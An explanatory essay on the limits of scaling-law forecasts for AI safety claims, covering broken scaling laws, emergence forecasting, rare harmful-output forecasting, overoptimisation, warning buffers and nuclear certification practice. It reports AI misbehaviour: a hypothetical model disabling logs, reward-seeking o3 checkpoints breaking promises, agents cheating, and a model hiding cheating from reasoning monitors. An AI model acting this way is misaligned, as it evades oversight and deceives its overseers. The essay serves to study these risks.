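Small runs show signs of some breaks beforehand, and researchers have begun to measure how early those signs appear. Other breaks leave almost no trace in the data for any analysis to find, so the logging developer can't count on a warning. Even when no break is coming, a forecast from small runs can be uncertain, because several smooth curves may fit them about equally well.

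### Two laws for the same runs

Let x be training compute as a multiple of the smallest run's, and suppose a developer has trained models from x = 1 to x = 1,000. Two laws might describe their loss:

Law A: L(x) = 1.8 + 1.2x^-0.15

Law B: L(x) = 1.9 + 1.1x^-0.17

| Compute (x) | Loss under law A | Loss under law B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.650 | 2.644 |
| 100 | 2.401 | 2.403 |
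| 1,000 | 2.226 | 2.240 |
| 154,000 | 2.000 | 2.044 |
| 1,340,000 | 1.945 | 2.000 |

Within the tested range, the losses predicted by the two laws differ by at most about 0.015. If the measured losses scatter by about that much, a handful of runs can't show which law is right. Suppose a worrying ability appears when the loss falls to 2.0, and the developer wants to know how much compute that takes. Law A predicts 154,000 times the compute of the smallest run, and law B predicts 1,340,000 times, nearly nine times as much.

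When law A reaches a loss of 2.0, law B's predicted loss is only about 2 per cent higher. But law B is almost flat by then. It falls by less than 0.05 over the next tenfold increase in compute, so reaching 2.0 takes nearly ten times as much compute under law B. As a rule of thumb, the error in the crossing point is the error in the curve's height divided by its slope. With a threshold of 1.85, law A crosses at about 1.6 billion times the compute of the smallest run, and law B never crosses because its irreducible loss is 1.9.

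The two laws would therefore help a developer predict the loss from a given budget, but they are of little use for a safety claim about the size at which an ability appears.

Lourie and colleagues found the same pattern in real training runs. They fitted a scaling law to several independent samples, each based on 128 runs of their small models. The fitted curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss, the constant that determines the far end of the curve, varied widely. They conclude that these estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off. They also point out that an error at the smallest or largest size tilts the whole line and does more damage than an error in the middle, so a few well-separated sizes should be more informative than many similar ones.

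The forecast for the logging rate has a similar weakness, even though that rate rises instead of levelling off. Suppose the developer sees ten disabled logs at each of the three sizes. Counts of ten typically vary by about a third through chance, so the rate could easily be growing by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to 2.5 per tenfold increase in compute, instead of 2. Three tenfold increases later, the forecast is 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of 2.5. The upper end of that range is 1 in 4,000, which is over the limit of 1 in 5,000.

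More testing would solve this problem. If the developer ran about 26 million tasks in total, enough to find about 47 disabled logs at each size, it could be 95 per cent confident that the planned model's rate will stay below the limit. That confidence depends on the rate growing by the same factor at every step up to the planned model's size.

### A formula with breaks in it

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that lets the slope change. With one break, it is

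y = a + b · x^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1·f)

Here y is the measured quantity, such as loss or error rate, and x is compute, data or model size. The constant a corresponds to the irreducible loss, b sets the height of the curve, and c0 is the exponent before the break. The break happens around x = d, and c1 is the change in the exponent. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law. When x is far above d, the factor is close to (x/d)^(−c1), so the exponent becomes c0 + c1. The constant f sets how gradual the break is, with larger values spreading it over a wider range of x. Each further break multiplies the power law by another factor of the same kind and adds three more constants.

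Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on a public collection of scaling data. They fitted each formula to results from the smaller training sets and used it to predict results on the larger ones. Theirs had the lowest error on 50 of 72 image-recognition tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. It can also describe double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. An ordinary power law can't do this because it only moves in one direction.

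The extra flexibility does not always help. When Hu and colleagues compared ways to predict task accuracy from loss, the broken law beat the ordinary S-shaped law on four of ten standard benchmarks and did worse on the other six. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the broken law that lets model size, data, training steps and hyperparameters all vary at once. In one of the paper's examples, this version extrapolates accurately to scales ten times larger in several of these variables at the same time.

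None of these successes involves predicting a sharp break from data that stop well before it. Caballero and colleagues tested this with small transformers learning to add four-digit numbers. Performance starts to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They averaged over 1,000 training runs at each dataset size, but could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included some points from 720 examples upwards. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had unlimited training runs, and the fit still needed points from about 415 upwards, where the break occurs.

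### How much a coming break changes the earlier results

The formula shows why. Suppose f is 0.5 and the rate at which models switch off the log doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, up to a break at 100 times the developer's largest run, then grows fivefold with each tenfold increase. At the largest run, x/d is 0.01, so (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.0001, and the rate differs from the unbroken law by about 2 parts in 100,000. The difference is even smaller at the smaller runs. But the planned model, at 1,000 times the compute of the largest run, would switch off the log in 1 task in 4,000 instead of the 1 in 10,000 predicted by the unbroken law.

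To measure such a small difference at the largest run, the developer would need to see about 2.5 billion disabled logs, which would take roughly 200 trillion tasks. The result depends heavily on how gradual the break is.

| Value of f | Change in the rate at the largest tested run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.002% |
| 0.25 | 0.0000001% |

Even the 8 per cent is hard to use, because with f = 2 the rates at the two smaller sizes also rise, by 2.5 and 0.8 per cent, and a straight line with a slightly steeper slope accounts for most of the change. Caballero has made the same point in an online comment, saying that predicting when a gradual break will come takes a very large number of training runs, and that no number of runs can predict a break that is sharp enough.

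A flat stretch of an error curve is also ambiguous. It can mean either that the model has stopped improving or that its rapid improvement has not yet begun, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. If the curve measures a dangerous skill, only the first would be reassuring.

### Measuring something that changes sooner

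So far, the developer has only one curve to go on. Another measurement may change before the behaviour does, and most early-warning methods look for such a measurement.

The simplest approach is to forecast a smoother substitute for the final score, such as the probability that a model gives to the right answer instead of the share of questions it gets right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that tries many substitutes on the early part of a training run, picks the one that extrapolates best and fits a power law to it. Across six benchmarks, its forecasts of the substitute, rather than of the final score, were off by an average of 3 per cent of the substitute's range. In post-training, it forecast the substitute at nearly twice the compute with an error of 3.8 per cent.

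A smooth substitute isn't always available. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that performance on two well-known benchmarks still rose suddenly when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. They therefore tried fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on the task. A model that scores no better than chance when given a few examples in its instructions may do better after fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning examples, the ability first appears in weaker models.

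The researchers turned this into a forecast. They fine-tuned many checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. For each amount, they estimated the pretraining loss at which performance begins to rise, and found that this point follows

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary set of instructions gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. They checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. When they used all the checkpoints, the forecasts for all four benchmarks were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most capable checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could work. It gave successful forecasts from models with 4.3 times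 less compute than the first model to show the ability on one benchmark, and 3.9, 2.3 and 1.9 times less on the others.

This is real progress on a previously unsolved problem, but a tolerance of 0.1 is generous. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens has a loss only about 0.1 lower than a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 555 billion, and training it takes five times the compute. The permitted error is therefore about as large as the distance the method forecasts ahead. Many of the forecasts were much more accurate than the tolerance required, but one on mathematics problems failed even though a forecast from weaker models had succeeded.

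Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. All three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero on a set of difficult programming problems. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion.

The logging developer could try something similar by fine-tuning small models to switch off the log. This might show when models become able to do it, but not when they start doing it unprompted, which is what the safety claim is about.

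### Watching for a known precursor

A model's internals can also change before its behaviour does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later starts solving new ones. The mechanism for solving new examples develops gradually while the model still relies on memory, and performance on them jumps when that mechanism takes over.

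Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether such hidden changes can give warning during a training run. The study looked at induction, in which a model continues a repeating sequence by copying what came next the last time. Earlier research had shown that another component forms first, one that makes each position attend to the token just before it. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15 per cent of the training needed to reach induction. Forecasts with a range of 300 steps were right for all 15 models Howe had set aside for testing. The training loss ranked the models equally well by when induction would appear, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

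Howe then fixed the rule before testing it in new settings. It was right for all ten models with a wider architecture and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. It also raised no false alarms on models that Howe had deliberately prevented from learning induction, which shows that it doesn't give a warning for every model.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which the precursor was useful for another reason. All ten models that could not learn induction set off the alarm. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well as the precursor removed the false alarms. The lead time also depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate multiplied it by 2.27. The ratio stayed roughly constant, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which the warning came. A rule based on this ratio was right for all five models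 in a further test.

These tests are unusually careful, but they cover one simple ability in very small models, and researchers already knew its precursor. In Howe's earlier work on grokking, a general-purpose signal that didn't require knowing a precursor at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it produced false alarms, and it turned out to have been detecting mainly the changes Howe had made to the training. Howe notes that most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor.

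The lead is also short. A developer who gets a warning about 84% of the way to the break can pause the run and test the model, which is valuable, but the warning comes too late for deciding whether to begin. The fine-tuning method can inform that decision, but its lead is only up to about four times the compute, while the logging developer wants to look ahead by a factor of 1,000.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

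Forecast intervals usually leave out the possibility that the true curve has a different shape from the fitted one, so a narrow interval does not show that a surprise is unlikely. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives an example using simulated runs. The 90 per cent band around its forecast widens with distance from the tested sizes, because a small error in the exponent matters more the further the curve extends. But Zhao and Ren calculate the band on the assumption that the power law and its irreducible loss are correct, so it covers only uncertainty about the curve's exponent and height.

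Fits to small runs can agree closely with one another and still mispredict larger runs. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the runs that used less compute, and predicted the loss of those that used the most. They repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the runs to see how much the result depended on which ones were included. The typical error was 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss, so the predictions were off by a factor of about 1.4. Across the resamples, this error stayed almost entirely between 0.328 and 0.334. The fits were all wrong by about the same amount because the formula does not suit networks that see the same data many times. The error was only 0.023 on the language models for which Hoffmann and colleagues designed the formula.

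One remedy is to base the interval on the formula's errors on runs left out of the fit. Conformal prediction, which Bryant and Liu recommend and Howe used, works this way. The interval then accounts for a badly chosen formula, provided that the new run resembles the ones left out. Howe's first rule predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning, but at half the learning rate, the typical gap was about 2,200 steps.

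Another option is to allow for many possible curves. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial scaling curves, some with as many as three breaks, so that it could give a range of predictions for a real one. But they left out curves that were falling where the data stopped and broke later, because including them made the predictions excessively uncertain, since "almost anything could happen". That choice is sensible for forecasting ordinary runs, but it excludes the possibility that the interval most needs to cover for a safety claim.

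The chance of a break therefore has to be estimated from something other than the fit. The logging developer's trend has held over two tenfold increases in compute, and the claim depends on it holding over three more. Suppose each tenfold step has the same unknown chance of containing a break, and that every value of this chance was equally likely before testing began. The probability that the trend holds for three more steps is then one half, and it would reach 95 per cent only if the trend had already held for 56 steps. These assumptions are crude. A good record for similar behaviours in other models would justify a higher figure, and so would knowing what causes the behaviour, but running more tasks on the same three models would not.

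## Which fitted laws are already used to argue that AI systems are safe?

Most scaling laws predict loss or skill, but a few predict something that could appear directly in a safety claim, such as the chance that a model gives dangerous instructions to at least one of its users. The best-tested of these predicts how an existing model will behave in much heavier use. Anthropic and Google extrapolate more loosely in their published safety arguments, relying on experience with earlier models or on warning thresholds set below the level of danger.

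### Rare failures in heavy use

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries, see no harmful answer, and release it to people who send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting from the small test how dangerous the worst query will be in heavier use.

The method uses information from failed attempts to get a harmful output. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query it refuses 9,999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful output the query's elicitation probability. If the output is one particular sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without seeing the model write it.

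They then look at how steeply the elicitation probability rises among the worst queries. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n reaches, the law is

−log Q(n) = K · n^(−k)

K and k are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so Q(n) rises towards 1. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in a million for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The law then predicts the rest of this table.

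| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who ran the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

The formula has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three families. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel family, which leads to this law. But the theory doesn't determine how many queries it takes before the ten worst follow the pattern.

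To test the law, they generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the law to the ten highest scores in samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, then predicted how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would be, up to 900 times as many as in the sample. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each sample. They also used the law to make two other kinds of forecast.

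| Quantity predicted | Typical error of the tail law | Typical error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in total | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The forecasts are more useful than an error of a factor of 50 suggests, because a minority of very bad misses produces it. For the worst query, 72 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28 per cent were wrong by a geometric average factor of more than 3,000. Most of those misses must involve small probabilities, because the average gap between the predicted and true probability was under 0.02. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within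 a factor of ten.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the tail law underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. If a developer had multiplied each forecast by ten as a margin, the true value would have exceeded the forecast at most 14 per cent of the time in the test from 900 to 90,000 queries. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are not nearly reliable enough to support a claim about a catastrophic harm.

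The total risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. A developer who relied only on the law for the worst query would be falsely reassured, which is why the third row of the table matters.

The probability of one exact sentence is an imperfect measure of harm because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions for the worst query were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

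They also tried the method on behaviour closer to the logging example. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer sought power, avoided shutdown or copied the model elsewhere. The method's forecasts of how many system prompts would lead the model to choose the bad answer were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it controls a real server.

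These results could support a claim such as "among the next 90,000 queries of this kind, none will produce the instructions more than once in N attempts". The claim has to be limited to queries "of this kind" because Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their source. Their experiments therefore don't measure how accurate the forecasts would be if users began asking different things. The researchers acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it.

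Suppose the developer's forecast for 100,000 queries is the 1 in 60 from the table. Then somebody publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards, that works half the time. If one query in 1,000 uses it, the model will give about 50 harmful answers in 100,000 queries. A better fit to the old queries would not have helped, because none of them used the jailbreak. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the law continuously on live use, which would reveal such a change sooner and reduce how far each forecast has to extrapolate.

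They also think the law could extend to billions of queries, because this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, over a thousand times larger than the largest increase they checked when forecasting the worst query. A type of query that makes up one in ten million would probably be missing from a test of 1,000 queries but appear about 100 times in a billion.

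The logging developer has a different problem, because the law describes one finished model and the planned model does not exist yet. The method could still let the developer measure the small models with fewer tasks. If switching off the log always involves the same command, the developer can use a few thousand tasks to calculate how likely each small model is to write that command, instead of running millions of tasks and waiting for it to happen. The three points on the curve would be more accurate, but the developer would still have to extend the curve by a factor of 1,000 in compute.

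### Training too hard against an imperfect measure

An older group of laws predicts when further training starts to make a language model's answers worse. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. The reward model only approximates those preferences, so a language model trained hard enough against it eventually produces answers that get high scores but are worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

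Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly overoptimisation happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked its score from the large one, which they treated as the true score.

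They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a number that is zero when the language model's output probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original ones. With d as the square root of this divergence, the change in the true score was

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the developer generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The constant α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how fast the damage builds up. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

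For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when the developer picks the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the true score to 1.16, even though the reward model's score rises.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it at values up to 60,000, so this was a true advance prediction. The extrapolation was much longer in n than in d. The number of answers rose by a factor of 60, but d rose by only 30 per cent, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

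The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak score for sizes in between. They found no equally clean law for the amount of training data. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. Someone who had tested only the smallest datasets might have concluded that more data doesn't help.

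A law like this could support a claim that a certain amount of training will not push the true score past its peak. It would not cover mistakes in the human judgements. If people approve of a completed task without noticing that the model switched off the log, the "true" score rewards the harm. Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they studied could not do.

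The formula has since worked in a setting it was not designed for. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments of the answers replace the true score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. This is encouraging evidence that the formula's shape is invariant, but its constants still have to be fitted again.

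A recent study fills the gap that Gao and colleagues left on training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, started with a simple mathematical model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with spread σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement in true quality cannot exceed

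σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula combines two separate limits. A model that stays within a divergence of K from one that ignores quality can gain at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the developer cannot expect to do better than the best of that many random draws. The smaller limit applies.

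If p is 1 per cent and there are 300,000 comparisons, the amount of data becomes the limit at a divergence of about 8.7. Training past this point cannot raise the maximum gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data moves the point to 11.0 and raises the maximum gain by only 12 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the humans, smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and did clearly better than formulas in which the benefit grows faster with data. As with other scaling laws, this close fit does not establish what happens far outside the tested range. But a developer can use the derivation to identify which assumptions to check, such as whether answer quality follows a normal distribution at the extremes.

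The practical result is a rule for when to stop training, which is valuable because a developer can mostly measure its inputs beforehand. But the rule concerns average quality, so a developer who follows it may avoid making the model worse overall and still learn nothing about a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves identically to one that aims to do the job well, as long as the grader rewards good work.

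Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must have affected what they do.

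The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The run was meant to build capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
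|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied by test. The preferences of parties other than the grader had a fairly constant influence, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

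This is a worrying trend, but it is not yet a fitted law. No one has used a formula to predict a later checkpoint or a second training run, and the two checkpoints in the table are too few to determine one. A straight line through the gaps would reach 140 percentage points after another step of the same length, but the gap cannot exceed 100. A straight line through the difference in log-odds, which keeps the gap within that limit, would give about 96 points. Both extrapolations assume that the training stays the same.

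The method also changes the behavior it measures. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut the rate of broken promises well below the model's usual level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies' rates is therefore better evidence than either rate alone, and neither rate predicts how often the model would break promises in ordinary use.

There is reason to expect more of this behaviour as training grows. *CoT Monitoring* reports that as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found more complex ways to cheat that were harder to detect, though the paper describes this evidence as anecdotal. But *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both can be true if developers changed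 their training in response to the problem, in which case a curve fitted to the older models would have missed the improvement.

A useful law would have to take the training method as an input. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is a step toward such a law because it provides a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Warning thresholds and the size of a buffer

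Large AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would be dangerous and what precautions to take against them. Companies test their models at intervals, so a model might pass the dangerous level between two tests. One remedy is to add a buffer by setting the warning threshold below the dangerous level.

Google has used an "early warning alert threshold" as a buffer. The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier Google model, may have reached the threshold for helping people with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Google had already put precautions in place while it was still evaluating the risk, which is how a buffer should work, provided that it is big enough.

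How far below the limit the alarm should be set depends on how much the risk can grow before the next test. Suppose the logging developer tests the model each time training compute has grown fourfold and wants to keep the rate of disabled logs below 1 in 5,000. If the rate doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, it grows by a factor of 1.5 between tests, so an alarm at about 1 in 7,600 is early enough. If the rate might start growing fivefold with each tenfold increase, it could grow by a factor of 2.6 between tests, so the alarm has to sound at about 1 in 13,200.

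A fitted law can justify the first of these buffers, but the second depends on a judgement about the worst plausible break from that law, which the small runs may not reveal. More frequent testing reduces the need for that judgement. If the developer tests after every doubling of compute, an alarm at about 1 in 8,100 is enough even for the faster growth. However often it tests, the developer should widen the buffer to allow for errors in the test itself.

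Compute is also an imperfect guide to when to test a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to apply because a company knows its compute before training starts. But it depends on a stable relation between compute and capability, and better methods, such as the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and data, keep changing that relation. The o3 checkpoints also show that a model's behaviour can change a great deal during reinforcement learning while its size stays the same.

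Choosing the dangerous level involves even more guesswork. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google described its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It uses them as a rough guide to which scenarios deserve priority. A precise buffer below such a level can therefore seem more accurate than it is.

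Companies can also change the thresholds. Three versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but if it raises one, it has to justify the buffer again, even if the model has not changed.

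The *Risk Report* also extrapolates without a formula. Anthropic concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes this unlikely in the current ones. Others draw on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, on the particular way Anthropic trained these models and on its direct assessment of them.

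A good record across earlier models is evidence of safety, but limited evidence on its own. Under the same crude assumptions as for a break in the logging trend, if ten earlier models didn't have a particular problem, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the next one does. The record also counts only if the company would have noticed the problem in the earlier models.

Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Such a change could weaken several of the supporting claims at once, so these claims are not independent evidence. Anthropic also claims that its monitoring and other protections would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, and this part of the argument depends less on any trend. The logging developer could similarly have a separate system restart the log, which would help whether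 or not the forecast is right.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In July 2025, according to TNW (2026), around forty researchers from the main AI companies and other organisations called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The amount of suspicious language in the text may have a very regular relation to how often a model cheats, which makes it a tempting measure of cheating, but training can change this relation.

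In October 2026, Google described a case in which training put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The results come from a small training run that was not part of any model Google released.

During the run, language associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting cheating became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

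If those features track the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. Cheats mentioned in the model's text fell from 89 to 80, while unmentioned cheats rose from 11 to 46. A developer who relied on the original relation between language and cheating would have estimated 39 cheats at the end, less than a third of the 126, and concluded that cheating was becoming rare.

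In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was hidden from the training process, and the language about cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention cheating less. The original relation did not hold under this pressure, which a developer worried about cheating might be tempted to apply. Keeping such pressure off the written reasoning should help preserve the relation, but does not guarantee it.

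Models that can recognise a test raise the same problem, because their good behaviour during a test is not a reliable guide to their behaviour in use. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated their experiment as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

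## How do engineers certify designs with laws nobody can derive?

Nuclear regulators have relied on fitted laws for decades to keep reactor fuel from overheating. These laws predict a sudden regime change that can quickly damage the fuel, and nobody has fully derived them from physics. Regulators accept them because engineers have triggered the change many times in the laboratory, measured the prediction error, and kept reactors a calculated margin away from the change.

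### A sudden loss of cooling

Reactor fuel sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flows past them. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, bubbles form on the hot cladding and break away, and cooler water replaces them, which removes heat very efficiently. But if the cladding gives off too much heat, the bubbles seem to crowd together and keep liquid water off the surface. The heat then has to cross a layer of vapour, which conducts it far less well, while the fuel keeps producing as much heat as before. The cladding can soon become hot enough to weaken or melt. In a boiling-water reactor, the usual danger is dryout, in which the thin film of water on the cladding disappears.

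Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019) call both events critical boiling transitions in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*. They wrote the framework for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides whether a company's model of the transition is good enough for reactor safety analysis. They published it as a draft for comment, drawing on about 40 years of the agency's reviews. For a pressurised-water reactor, the model predicts the critical heat flux, the heat flow through each square metre of cladding at which the transition happens. Its inputs are usually five to ten quantities, such as the pressure, the flow of water and the proportion of steam in it.

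Engineers use what they know of the physics to choose the formula's shape and then fit its constants to experiments, so they call these models semi-empirical. Kaizer and colleagues know of no complete first-principles account of the transition. Bubble crowding is especially hard to explain because it depends on turbulence and on processes at several scales at once. CASL (2018), a US consortium for reactor simulation, says that experts do not agree on the mechanism. It also found that fitted formulas match particular experiments well but often fail outside the range of those experiments, while physics-based models rely on limited understanding.

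### What the regulator checks

The framework is a generic safety case with three main claims: the experimental data are appropriate, the company built the model logically, and comparisons with experiments have established how accurate it is. Kaizer and colleagues split these into smaller claims and rank the evidence a company might offer for each.

One of the smaller claims is that the formula contains every variable it needs. The weakest evidence for this is that it includes every variable the experimenters measured. Stronger evidence is that it includes the variables that earlier models commonly used and that experts think matter most. The strongest would be a demonstration from first principles that no needed variable is missing. The NRC has usually accepted the second kind of evidence, and Kaizer and colleagues describe the third as an ideal.

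In a typical experiment, engineers pump water past a bundle of electrically heated rods and slowly raise the power until a sensor inside a rod shows a sudden jump in temperature, usually of 11 to 28 °C in under a second. Every data point therefore comes from the regime change itself, which is a major advantage over the AI forecasts in earlier sections, where the data usually stop before any break. The rods have to resemble real fuel closely because small differences in the parts that hold them in place can change the flow. For pressurised-water reactors, a 5-by-5 bundle often stands in for a 17-by-17 assembly.

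The NRC is flexible about how a company arrives at its formula. The company should explain its reasoning, and the predictions should change smoothly and in physically sensible ways. But Kaizer and colleagues write that a company could in principle guess both the formula and its constants, and the model would still be acceptable if it passed the later checks.

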